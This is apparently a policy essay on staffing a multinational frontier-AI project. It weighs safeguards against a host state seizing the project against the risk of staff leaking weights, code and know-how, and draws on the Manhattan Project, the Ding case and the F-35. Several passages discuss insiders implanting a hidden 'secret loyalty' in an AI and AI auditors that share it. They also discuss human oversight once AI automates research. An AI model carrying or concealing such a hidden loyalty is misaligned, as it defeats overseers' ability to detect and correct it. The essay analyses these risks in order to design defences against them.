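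Encryption protects the stored weights, but not while the model is running, because the chips then need usable weights and the host controls the building. It also does nothing about a copy made before the weights were encrypted. Foreign engineers could help with both problems by watching the training run end, checking that every unencrypted copy is gone, and looking for strange equipment in the machine room. They would need to be present at a few critical moments and know where copies can be hidden, but they would not need to know how to train the model.

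MacAskill would also put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the United States broke away, it would have half the chips and one part of the key. The other eight founders would have the rest of the chips and more than enough parts of the key to decrypt the weights. They could continue without the United States, but only if they had people who knew how to run the model and, to keep up, how to improve it. If the project had employed mostly Americans, the partners might own a working data centre and have nobody who could operate it properly. Providing these people is perhaps the most valuable thing that mixed staffing would add to the technical safeguards, but it requires the partners' nationals to learn the same things that a national programme would want to know.

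The third safeguard would give the leaders of all the founding members shut-off switches for the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept this. He offers a milder version, suggested by Finnveden, in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The partners could then deny their chips to a government that broke the agreement, but the American chips would keep running.

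Either version requires someone to decide when to act. A government that shut down or destroyed chips worth billions because of a rumour would do enormous damage to its allies and itself, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late. Trusted staff inside the project could provide some of that proof. They could also check regularly that the switches still worked, since a careful host would want to disconnect them before attempting a seizure.

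An insider might also be able to bypass MacAskill's safeguards by copying the model weights, if the project's security were no better than that of AI companies when Belfield wrote. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. No AI company had then reached the third, which is supposed to stop most criminal gangs and insiders.

### Staff who are loyal, expelled or too few

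Foreign staff may not be willing to help their home governments. A Dutch or Korean engineer at the AI company that MacAskill's project would hire might have lived in California for fifteen years, own shares in the company and hope to become an American citizen. It would be unwise for the Dutch or Korean government to count on a warning from that engineer. Secondees have stronger ties to home and a job waiting for them there, so they would probably be a more reliable check on the host, but they are also more likely to take what they have learned home.

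Foreign staff could also attempt a seizure themselves. Davidson and colleagues think that rival powers will probably have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. A few insiders, supported by a large cyber operation and research effort at home, might manage to give the AI a secret loyalty to their own state. Mixed staffing would make it easier for member states to place such people. Insiders from several countries might also act together, which would defeat a rule that approvers must have different nationalities.

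Staff members' loyalty to their home countries would be an advantage if the project's own managers stopped obeying the member states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Employees who felt that they belonged to the project might side with its managers, while secondees would have more reason to object.

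A host could also remove the foreign staff first. The IAEA group hoped that expelling foreign staff from an enrichment plant would serve as an alarm, and a sudden expulsion from an AI project would probably have the same effect. But a host could act more gradually, using a real or invented spy as grounds to suspend everyone's access during a long security review. It could also leave the foreign staff in place and take over the company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the US president to compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Whether a president could use it to take control of AI development is disputed, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

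The partners could connect staffing to the technical safeguards by agreeing in advance to withhold their parts of the key if the host suspended their staff for more than a day or two. The host would then immediately lose the ability to decrypt stored weights, without the partners first having to argue about its motives. It could still use a model that was already running.

A more ordinary problem would be having too few foreign staff in the right places. Suppose that three randomly chosen employees have to approve each important change. If 5 per cent of the staff are foreign, the chance that at least one of the three is foreign is only 14 per cent. If half the staff are foreign, it is 88 per cent. The project could guarantee a foreign approver with very few foreign staff by reserving one of the three places for them. The British were less than one per cent of the technical staff at Los Alamos,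 and even the group leaders among them had no power to approve or refuse anything on Britain's behalf. This kind of protection depends much more on which posts the partners hold, and what authority comes with them, than on how many of their citizens work there.

### If AI does the engineers' work

Staff who refuse an order or go home put pressure on the host only while it needs human workers. The central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. If AI systems replaced the engineers, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him without any other person knowing. Davidson and colleagues expect AI projects to automate their research because the rewards would be great and the barriers few.

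They therefore want people to keep some control after the project no longer needs their labour. Different human teams would control different stages of development, and several teams and outside auditors would have access to the best research AI, so that no small group could build in a loyalty that the others could not detect. In a joint project, the teams could come from different countries. These staff would mostly read logs, approve changes and run audits with the help of AI. They would slow the project by design, so its managers would often be tempted to remove them to save time.

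The auditors would also have to trust the AI that helped them. Davidson and colleagues point out that if one project is far ahead, only its own systems may be good enough to inspect its models, and those systems could share the hidden loyalty. Several competing projects could check each other. Merging them into a joint project with a monopoly would remove this protection, and mixed staffing would first have to make up for that loss. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralising development is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they say they are very uncertain.

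Dismissing the human staff would also be risky for the person attempting the seizure. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to take power has to trust it, because he cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. A cautious plotter might therefore keep some engineers to watch the AI, but he would presumably choose them himself and would be unlikely to pick staff seconded by the partners.

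Mixed staffing would protect a project best while people still do most of the technical work. The protection would weaken as AI takes over that work, which is also when the project becomes most worth seizing. How long the protection would last depends on how fast this happens. MacAskill writes in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks AI's improvement of its own software is more likely to have a fairly muted effect. If the effect is muted, the host would need its engineers for longer, and their refusal would matter more.

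## What staff could carry out of a frontier AI project

The engineers who could recognise a seizure would also know things that a national programme wants. How much they could help such a programme depends on what they take with them. They could remember some of it but would have to copy the rest. Most of it loses value as other developers catch up, and much of it is useful only to a programme with a large number of its own chips.

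### Six things to take

The entries in this table are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly each kind of knowledge goes out of date.

| What leaves | Remember or copy? | How fast it goes stale | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy | Within months, if others release equally good models | Enough chips to run the model |
| Code | Copy, though engineers remember its design | About a year, or sooner if the chips change | Similar chips and people who can adapt the code |
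| Algorithmic know-how | Mostly remember | Months to a couple of years | Compute, data and engineers |
| Data recipes | Remember the outline, copy the details | Slowly for cleaning methods, faster for the rest | The data itself, including expert labelling |
| Failed experiments | Remember | Unevenly | A research programme that would have tried the same things |
| Skill in running large training | Remember; nobody can copy it | Several years | A computing cluster large enough to need it |

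Nobody could memorise a model's weights, but those of a model as large as xAI's Grok 4 would fit on a portable drive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) as OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion. That is almost three trillion parameters, which would fill about three terabytes at one byte each.

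Code is much smaller, but still too long to memorise. An engineer who knows how the training software is organised could recreate it in their home country, given time and capable colleagues. Copied code would save that time only if the recipient had similar hardware. For example, software that spreads a training run across Google's own chips would need substantial rewriting to work on Nvidia's.

Staff can often explain algorithmic know-how in a conversation, for example how to adjust the settings as a model gets bigger or which design gives the best results for the money. This know-how is especially valuable to a programme short of chips. Abecassis and colleagues say DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, got fairly close to the best models at lower cost, partly through better designs.

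A data recipe specifies what data a developer trains on, in what proportions, and how the developer cleans it. A good recipe can make up for a surprisingly large gap in model size. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks through better data selection and cleaning alone, though those benchmarks measure only part of what a model can do. A returning engineer could apply a remembered recipe to public text from the internet, which makes up most training data. The expert answers and labels that developers pay for are harder to replace. The engineer would have to copy them, or the national programme would have to hire its own experts.

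Knowledge of failed experiments can also mislead the recipient, who might give up too early on a method that failed on one generation of models but may work on a larger one.

Skill in managing large training runs is mostly tacit knowledge. On a big cluster, chips and cables fail during a run, and a model's performance sometimes gets worse for no obvious reason. Experienced staff have a better idea of whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the settings. But they may rely on specialist colleagues who stay behind when they leave, as the British bomb designers relied on American plutonium chemists.

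### How much compute know-how can replace

The compute a developer needs for a given result falls each year as methods improve. Suppose it falls by a factor of g each year, and a returning engineer knows methods L years ahead of the national programme's. With the engineer's methods, the programme can get as much from its chips as it would have got from g^L times as many chips with its old methods.

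If g is 3, six months of know-how is equivalent to having 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times the compute, so a training run that would have needed 100,000 chips needs about 58,000. If g is 6, the multiplier is about 2.4.

This is a small advantage compared with the differences between countries. Abecassis and colleagues count AI chips in "H100 equivalents", the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. In October 2025 their count was 1,079,000 for the United States, about 14 times the 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan).

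| Lead in know-how | Worth in compute, g = 3 | Gap left | Worth in compute, g = 6 | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 14x | 1x | 14x |
| 3 months | 1.3x | 10x | 1.6x | 8.7x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 7.9x | 2.4x | 5.6x |
| 1 year | 3x | 4.6x | 6x | 2.3x |
| 2 years | 9x | 1.5x | 36x | None |

To make up for the whole gap, the know-how would have to be about two years and five months ahead at g = 3, or about a year and a half ahead at g = 6. Few engineers are likely to be that far ahead of capable researchers elsewhere.

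The value of g is uncertain, but a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, allows a rough check. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the study found that having 16 times China's training compute would by itself put the United States about 13 months ahead. This implies that the frontier advances as fast as it would if compute alone were growing about 13-fold a year.

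Part of that growth comes from compute. Belfield thinks the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or nearly fourfold growth a year. Better methods and data would then have to supply the remaining threefold to fourfold. This estimate is closer to 3 than to 6, but it relies on a second-hand summary and a projection.

On the same figures, six months of know-how would bring a national programme forward by only about three months, because part of the frontier's progress comes from developers using more compute, which the engineer cannot take home.

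The formula could overestimate the recipient's gain because it assumes that the recipient learns everything the project knew. One person usually knows only part of it and may have trouble persuading new colleagues to change their methods. The formula could also underestimate the gain because it counts only the compute saved in training. Knowing what failed, or how to rescue a faltering run, also saves months of staff time.

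The advantage of hiring the engineer also fades. If the national programme would have learned the same methods from publications within six months, its only lasting gain from hiring her is whatever it builds in that time.

### How reliable the chip counts are

Abecassis and colleagues took their figures from a database of large computing clusters, which the research group Epoch AI has since discontinued. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, so the totals are much too low. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, more than the blueprint's total for the entire United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million for China, about 12 times the blueprint's figure.

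The ratio between countries may be more accurate than the totals, because Epoch believed that its coverage was broadly representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic chip production, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

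Epoch gives no separate figure for the rest of the G7, but its estimate leaves only 18 per cent for all countries other than the United States and China. Even if the other six G7 countries had all of it, the United States would still have four times as much. Closing that gap would require know-how about 15 months ahead at g = 3, or about nine months ahead at g = 6. The real gap is probably much larger, since those six countries share the 18 per cent with the rest of the world.

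A chip's location does not settle who can use it. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of it is outside the United States. A French or Japanese programme could not simply take over American-owned chips in its own country, but it might rent them, or rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute remotely. A US rule of November 2026 restricts remote access for Chinese companies, but its limit on rented compute is not aimed at allies.

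National totals may also exaggerate the disadvantage, because a national programme competes with one project rather than with every chip in the United States. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half its compute for research and training, and that half was equivalent to roughly 850,000 H100s. If Epoch's old database covered the usual 10 to 20 per cent of clusters in the rest of the G7, those countries had the equivalent of between 400,000 and 800,000. At the top of that range, they could nearly have matched OpenAI's research and training compute, but only if six governments had worked together and taken almost every AI chip from existing users.

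A government acting alone would have much less. It would also have to get most of its chips from companies, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities own a shrinking share of the largest systems.

The compute requirement is also rising quickly. Belfield estimates that the largest training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100 equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, puts the combined capacity of more than 60 of the world's biggest sites, some still under construction, at about 12 million in July 2026. A country that could turn leaked know-how into a frontier model today might be unable to do so by 2030.

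### Why stolen weights are different

The g^L calculation applies to a programme that has to train its own model. A programme that steals the weights of a trained model needs chips only to run it. With a fourteenth of the project's compute, it could run about a fourteenth as many copies, each as capable as the original.

A few copies of the model would be enough for many uses. A military or intelligence service could, for example, use them to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. It could also retrain the model for its own purposes, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

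Stolen weights might not give an advantage for very long. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose developers publish the weights, were about four months behind closed ones. If that gap persisted, a thief would have only about four months before anyone could download a comparable model. Stolen weights would stay valuable for longer if developers stopped publishing the weights of models this capable. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for that once open models become dangerous enough.

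A model's weights would be worth more if it could do AI research, because a national programme could use it to help develop the programme's next model. The number of chips the programme had would then matter, since it would limit how many copies could run at once.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding's case is probably the best-documented recent theft of AI know-how by an employee. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

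The files described the chips and systems in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. In the table's terms, they were mostly code and hardware design, with some of the knowledge needed for large training runs. The published lists do not mention any model weights.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes what prosecutors said he did next. A young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he began joining its investor meetings. In 2023, while still working for Google, he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. An intern used his pass to make it look as though he was in the office. Zhisuan wrote in one document that its team had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

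It is unclear whether he could have done so. He would still have needed thousands of chips and a team to run them. But he had an advantage over someone with only the files, because he had worked on Google's systems for several years and could have explained them to new colleagues.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft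 Trial*, the theft is described as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

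Ding seems to have wanted to start a business. He was not a secondee or, as far as the court could establish, a spy for his government. A joint project would have people like him whatever nationalities it hired. If a theft benefited a member state, prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving what the thief intended. They might also need evidence from that state's government, which would have a say in running the project.

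### Lawsuits between AI companies

Know-how also moves between companies in the same country. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, claiming he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had not described any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

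These are accusations, and companies have commercial reasons to make them, so they are weak evidence of how much leaks. But they do illustrate which kinds of leak a court can deal with. Investigators can trace a copied file, and a judge can order someone to delete it. Proving that an engineer used a former employer's idea is much harder, particularly if her new colleagues might have thought of it themselves.

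### How international the laboratories already are

Company laboratories already employ people of many nationalities, who can take a good deal of know-how to other countries. A more exact estimate is difficult because the leading AI companies do not appear to publish the nationalities of their technical staff.

The blueprint's figure of 87 out of 100 leading researchers is only a rough proxy. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a subject on Google Scholar and counted those who worked outside the United States and China or originally came from another country. Many of the 100 may never have worked at a frontier company, and others may have lived in the United States for decades. The engineers who keep large training runs going may publish very little, so the list would miss them.

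A person's country of origin is also a poor guide to where she would take her knowledge, since an American might accept a well-paid job in Paris.

### What reaches other countries without any staff

National programmes can also learn from the models that companies release. Epoch's four-month lag is one measure of this. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put some open models only three months behind on certain capabilities, but said that open models in general were more than six months behind.

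Capability can also leak from closed models, because developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that a study by the Institute for Progress found China's best models about 6.5 months behind American ones, although the United States had around 16 times the training compute. Heffernan's account of the study says the gap would have been about 13 months without distillation. If this is right, distillation roughly halved the gap, and Chinese developers needed no one inside an American company to do it. China has rejected American accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously.

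A returning engineer can therefore add only what a country cannot get in these other ways. If a national programme already knows everything that went into the best open models, and this knowledge is four months behind the frontier, the engineer's know-how would be worth as much as multiplying the programme's compute by about 1.4 at g = 3, or 1.8 at g = 6.

For many countries, what the staff know would be worth more than that. Publishing a model's weights reveals its design but not necessarily its data recipe or the failed experiments, and an inexperienced programme may not be able to use even public methods. A joint project might also keep its best models to itself. Its staff would then know about methods that nobody outside could study, and their lead would grow.

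### What a joint project would add

How much leakage a joint project would add depends on what it replaced. If it replaced an American project that hired only US citizens, it would create a new route for know-how to reach the other member states. If it took over a company laboratory that already employed British, French and Canadian engineers, many of the same people would know much the same things as before.

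Secondees would be the clearest addition to the leakage risk that companies already face, because they are supposed to go home, while a company's foreign employees only may. They would also leave at regular intervals. Each returning engineer's know-how would lose value over time, but if a member state had four secondees on two-year terms and one came home every six months, its national programme would never have to rely on know-how more than six months old.

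Secondees would also go home to a government, which could do more with their knowledge than most private employers. It could put them in one laboratory, question them about what they had seen, and give them access to public supercomputers. The French atomic energy commission did much of this with the scientists who came back from Montreal.

Oversight work would add to what staff knew. An ordinary engineer at a company may see only one part of the training process, but a foreign auditor with enough access to find a hidden loyalty in a model might learn how the parts fit together. Four or five such auditors from one member state could probably tell its national programme more than a much larger number of its citizens working as ordinary engineers.

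## Limits on access and movement, and what they cost

A joint project can limit what auditors see and how soon secondees return to national laboratories. MAGIC, the single facility that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would have some of the strictest staff rules of any design. Its scientists would do compartmentalized work and undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements enforceable by prison, and they could not join similar AI projects after they left. Governments have used most of these restrictions before, with mixed results. Several of these restrictions would also make it harder for foreign staff to notice a seizure or tell anyone about it.

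### Compartmentalisation

General Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army divided plant blueprints so that each person learned as little as possible about the whole. In June 1943 the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed in detail what information they could share with each other and who could share it. The agreement excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. On the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

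Many Manhattan Project scientists thought compartmentalization slowed them down. Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress that without it the project could have had uranium-235 for bombs eighteen months earlier, because the policy had kept anyone from putting the relevant facts together. He was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and his figure cannot be checked. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. James Franck, another physicist, conceded after the war that the secrecy had been necessary but said it had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, believed compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

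Los Alamos itself was more open. Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory. Groves complained, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves still forbade talk of production schedules and engineering details at the other sites, although the laboratory needed this information. A frontier AI project would probably need a similar exception, because an engineer who wants to know why a model has got worse during training may have to look at the data, the code and the chips.

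Compartmentalisation can also hide a seizure. Officials gave workers at one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants a plausible but false account of what they were making. The managers of an AI project could likewise tell a foreign engineer that a secret training run was a routine test, and if she saw only one part of it, she might have no reason to doubt them. In late 1942 the British found that the Americans were using compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information from them. Groves also applied it to Congress, where only a few leaders knew what the project was for before 1945. This weakened a check within the host country.

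Even if each person knows only one compartment, a member state with a secondee in every compartment can pool their knowledge when they return home. To prevent this, the project would have to assign compartments by nationality. For example, a project with eight partners besides the host could divide the work into eight compartments and put staff from two partners in each. Every compartment would then have witnesses from two foreign partners, but each partner would see only a quarter of the work.

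This arrangement would protect well against a seizure that is visible inside one compartment, such as an unannounced training run. It would be weaker against a hidden loyalty built partly through the data and partly through the training code, because there might be no foreign engineer who saw both. The partners could share what they saw, but then each would learn more than its quarter. The project would also have to turn down the best candidate for a job if that person had the wrong nationality.

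### Vetting by the home state or by the host

Vetting is meant to catch spies and people vulnerable to blackmail. It does little about secondees who obey every rule and still remember what they learned when they go home at the end of their terms.

If home states vet their own people, the project has to trust clearances that it cannot check, as the Americans did when they accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs. If the host state vets everybody, it can find more spies, but it also chooses the people who are supposed to watch it. It could reject the partners' most capable auditors for security reasons that it refuses to disclose. A panel from several member states could hear appeals if at least some of its members could see the evidence.

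Hausenloy and colleagues want the selection process to consider conflicts of interest as well as expertise and security. A strict conflict-of-interest test would exclude most secondees because of their ties to home, but those ties also make them useful against a seizure.

The project may also relax its rules for people it badly needs. In July 1943 Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance despite his past communist associations, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Groves's judgement turned out well, but Peierls had also considered Fuchs essential, and Fuchs was a Soviet spy. An AI project would probably be most tempted to make exceptions for its best researchers, who could also leak the most.

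Lifestyle monitoring continues after someone is hired. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of nuclear facilities, where it covers scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. It might reveal bribes or growing debts. Whoever ran the monitoring would also learn which foreign staff were talking to their embassies. A host planning a seizure would find that useful, so the partners should at least share control of the monitoring.

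### Closed sites and security levels

Los Alamos had two fences, armed guards and passes that showed which areas a person could enter. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the surrounding area only in emergencies. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between the project's sites without Groves's permission. Even so, patrols found about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away, and Fuchs and Hall both spied there without knowing about each other.

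At a closed site, the project can keep model weights on machines with no connection to outside networks, forbid personal devices and search people at the door. These measures could make it much harder to steal weights, code or labelled data, but an engineer would still remember which methods worked.

The top two of RAND's five security levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to defend against determined states, with SL5 meant to withstand even the most capable. To set the levels, RAND listed 38 ways someone could attack a developer.

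The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an American effort, with about 50 participants from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry, to work out what SL5 would require. The task force says current best practice falls short of SL5 and thinks developers are unlikely to reach it before AI can automate AI research. It aims to enable American laboratories to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A joint project that moved to SL5 that quickly would have to vet its foreign staff again in the same period. Anyone whose clearance came late would be locked out, perhaps when the AI had become worth seizing. To avoid this, the partners could insist that their key people be vetted to the highest level in advance.

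Belfield draws on practice at government facilities to describe what working under SL4 or SL5 might be like. Staff might work in small, windowless rooms that can get hot and stuffy, without their phones or ordinary office software. They might have to tell investigators about their finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield expects rules like these to severely affect recruitment and the speed of research.

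Many such facilities also admit only citizens, and some require staff to have been born in the country. A joint project could not adopt either rule and keep its multinational staff. It would have to exempt member states' nationals, who are the people most likely to carry capability to a member state.

Strict security can help prevent a seizure, since it stops a small group from walking out with the weights. But whoever runs the security also controls the doors and the network. Under Belfield's plan that would be the Americans, who could shut the foreign staff out. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country such as Singapore. No main power would then control the building, although Singapore would have some of the same opportunities.

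Travel and communication rules need an exception that lets staff warn their home governments. A Dutch engineer, for example, could keep the right to speak in person to a cleared official from her own embassy, whom the host could not replace. The official might learn some secrets, but far fewer than a national laboratory would learn by employing her.

### Using a model without its weights

Member states could use the project's models without possessing them. In Belfield's first option, users in every participating country send requests to a central service, which runs the model and returns the answers. This hides the weights much as Urenco's sealed machines hide their parts. Members could still use the answers to train their own models, so the project would have to watch for suspicious patterns of requests.

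His second option, sending the weights to licensees in each country, would let them adapt the model for local use and run it closer to their customers. But each licensee would be another place from which the weights could leak to outsiders or to its own government.

The central service gives the host more power in a seizure, because the host can cut the other members off. It also gives those members little chance to inspect the model. They could test it for a hidden loyalty by asking it questions, but they could miss one that appears only in circumstances they did not think to test. With licensed copies, the partners would keep a working model if the host broke away, and their engineers could study it at home.

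The project could treat inspectors differently from ordinary users. A few foreign auditors could examine the weights in a sealed room, with tools that let them run tests but not copy files. They would learn more than users do about how the model works. Splitting the key to the stored weights among members would protect against theft by any one of them, without giving more people access to the model.

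### Rules for people who go home

MAGIC's vetting of research before it reaches signatories would catch methods in written papers, but a secondee could still describe them in conversation. If the host appointed the reviewers, those reviewers could also block an alarming audit report by claiming that it contained technical secrets. The project could handle audit warnings separately from research papers and let a warning leave without review if it followed an agreed format and contained no training details.

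Secrecy agreements are supposed to cover private conversations, such as those over dinner. The threat of prison might deter someone from passing on a secret for money or friendship, but it would also deter honest warnings, because a foreign engineer who suspects a seizure might not know whether the law would protect her if she were wrong. For a purely American project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that their disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe. But an American law written for reports to American officials might not protect a Dutch engineer who told her own government, so the treaty would have to state that she is protected.

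MAGIC's ban on similar work after leaving would address the most common route for leakage, which is staff lawfully returning home. Its effect would depend on how quickly other developers caught up. In the earlier example, an engineer with a six-month lead in methods gave the national programme the equivalent of 1.7 times its compute. If the programme would learn the same methods from public sources in six months anyway, a three-month wait would reduce this to about 1.3 times, and a six-month wait would eliminate the gain. If the project kept its methods secret and nobody rediscovered them, waiting would help much less.

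A ban would also delay the regular supply of know-how from secondees. If a secondee came home every six months, a six-month ban would mean that a national programme's newest know-how was six to twelve months old, instead of less than six. The ban would have less effect on the transfer of skill in managing large training runs, because that skill stays useful for years.

A long ban on working in the field after leaving would deter some good people from accepting a post, because a secondee from a national AI laboratory could not return to her old job. It could also make staff less willing to object, because an engineer who cannot work in her field for two years after leaving will be more reluctant to resign in protest. The project could reduce this problem by paying people during the ban, whatever their reason for leaving.

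### Who could enforce them

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would enforce these rules on staff. The host country could arrest a foreign engineer while she was still there, but once she went home it would need help from her own government, which might be her employer.

The wartime Army had more power over Americans than over foreigners. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army found Soviet informants at the Berkeley laboratory, had them dismissed, and drafted some into jobs where it could watch them. A man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory was a reserve officer, and the Army posted him to northern Canada. When it found secret material in his luggage, it took the material and transferred him to the Pacific. It could not have done this to a British scientist who had returned to Britain.

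A host today could ask for extradition, but France and Germany, for example, do not normally extradite their own citizens outside the European Union. It could sue in the home state's courts, but the home government could withhold evidence on national security grounds or give the engineer a job with a harmless title.

The project could hold back part of her salary until the ban ended, which would not require a court. This might work when a private company is trying to hire her, but a government that wanted her knowledge could reimburse her for the lost pay.

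The other members would therefore have to hold the state responsible, not the engineer. They could suspend its secondees, its use of the models or its share of the computing power. This would give governments a reason to discipline their own people, but only if the other members could detect the breach and were willing to punish it. A small member would have good reason to fear the penalty, but the host would have much less, because it controls the site and nobody could send its engineers home. Rules against outside work would thus constrain the host less than its partners, even though the host is the government best placed to attempt a seizure.

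### Access by contribution: the F-35

Belfield compares his project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies have limited access while the United States has first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities and gains the most from them. Partners joined the development phase at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid, and Britain was the only partner at the top level.

According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the eight partners hoped in return for "defined influence" over the aircraft's requirements, better relations with American aerospace companies and access to programme data. They did not have to share any later cost increases. GAO also warned that the large number of export authorisations needed to share technology would be a challenge. Delays in getting such authorisations would do more harm to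 an AI project whose methods change every few months than to an aircraft programme that runs for decades.

Basing each member's access on its contribution limits what the smaller partners can leak. The largest contributors get the most access, and they probably have the chips and engineers to use what they learn at home. But they may already know much of it, so they might gain less.

These tiers give small contributors too little protection against seizure. A small country that pays little may have as much to fear from a seizure as a large one, but would see much less of what goes on inside the project. The treaty could base each member's use of the models and share of the technology on its contributions, while giving every member the same right to inspect.

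The programme also shows that a lead country can remove a partner. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* reports that Congress then restricted money for delivering the aircraft to Turkey. Congress also set aside funds to replace Turkish parts suppliers and to convert Turkey's planned aircraft for the US Air Force. BAE Systems' *F-35* now lists seven partners besides the United States.

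The threat of expulsion could deter a member from leaking to an outsider, but it could equally deter them from complaining about the host. Turkey's experience suggests that making parts for a joint programme gives a partner little protection from expulsion if the lead country is willing to pay for replacements. Partners in an AI project would be safer if removing a member required the votes of several others.

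### Making leaked knowledge less useful

A joint project can also restrict what members do with the knowledge that reaches them. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid training runs outside MAGIC that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a lower threshold, above which developers would need a regulator's supervision. Cloud-computing companies would block runs that were too large, and signatories would check one another's enforcement.

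A limit of 10^24 operations is strict. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25, twenty times as many. But better methods let developers do more within the limit. The compute needed for a given result falls twentyfold in about two years and nine months if it drops to a third each year (g = 3), or in about a year and eight months if it drops to a sixth (g = 6). GPT-4 came out in 2023, so on either assumption a developer in late 2026 could probably match the original model without exceeding the limit.

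Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time. At g = 3, the members would have to cut it by two-thirds every year just to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable. Leaked methods would make this more urgent, because a member that had them could build a better model within the limit than the others expected. The ban also wouldn't stop anyone from running stolen weights.

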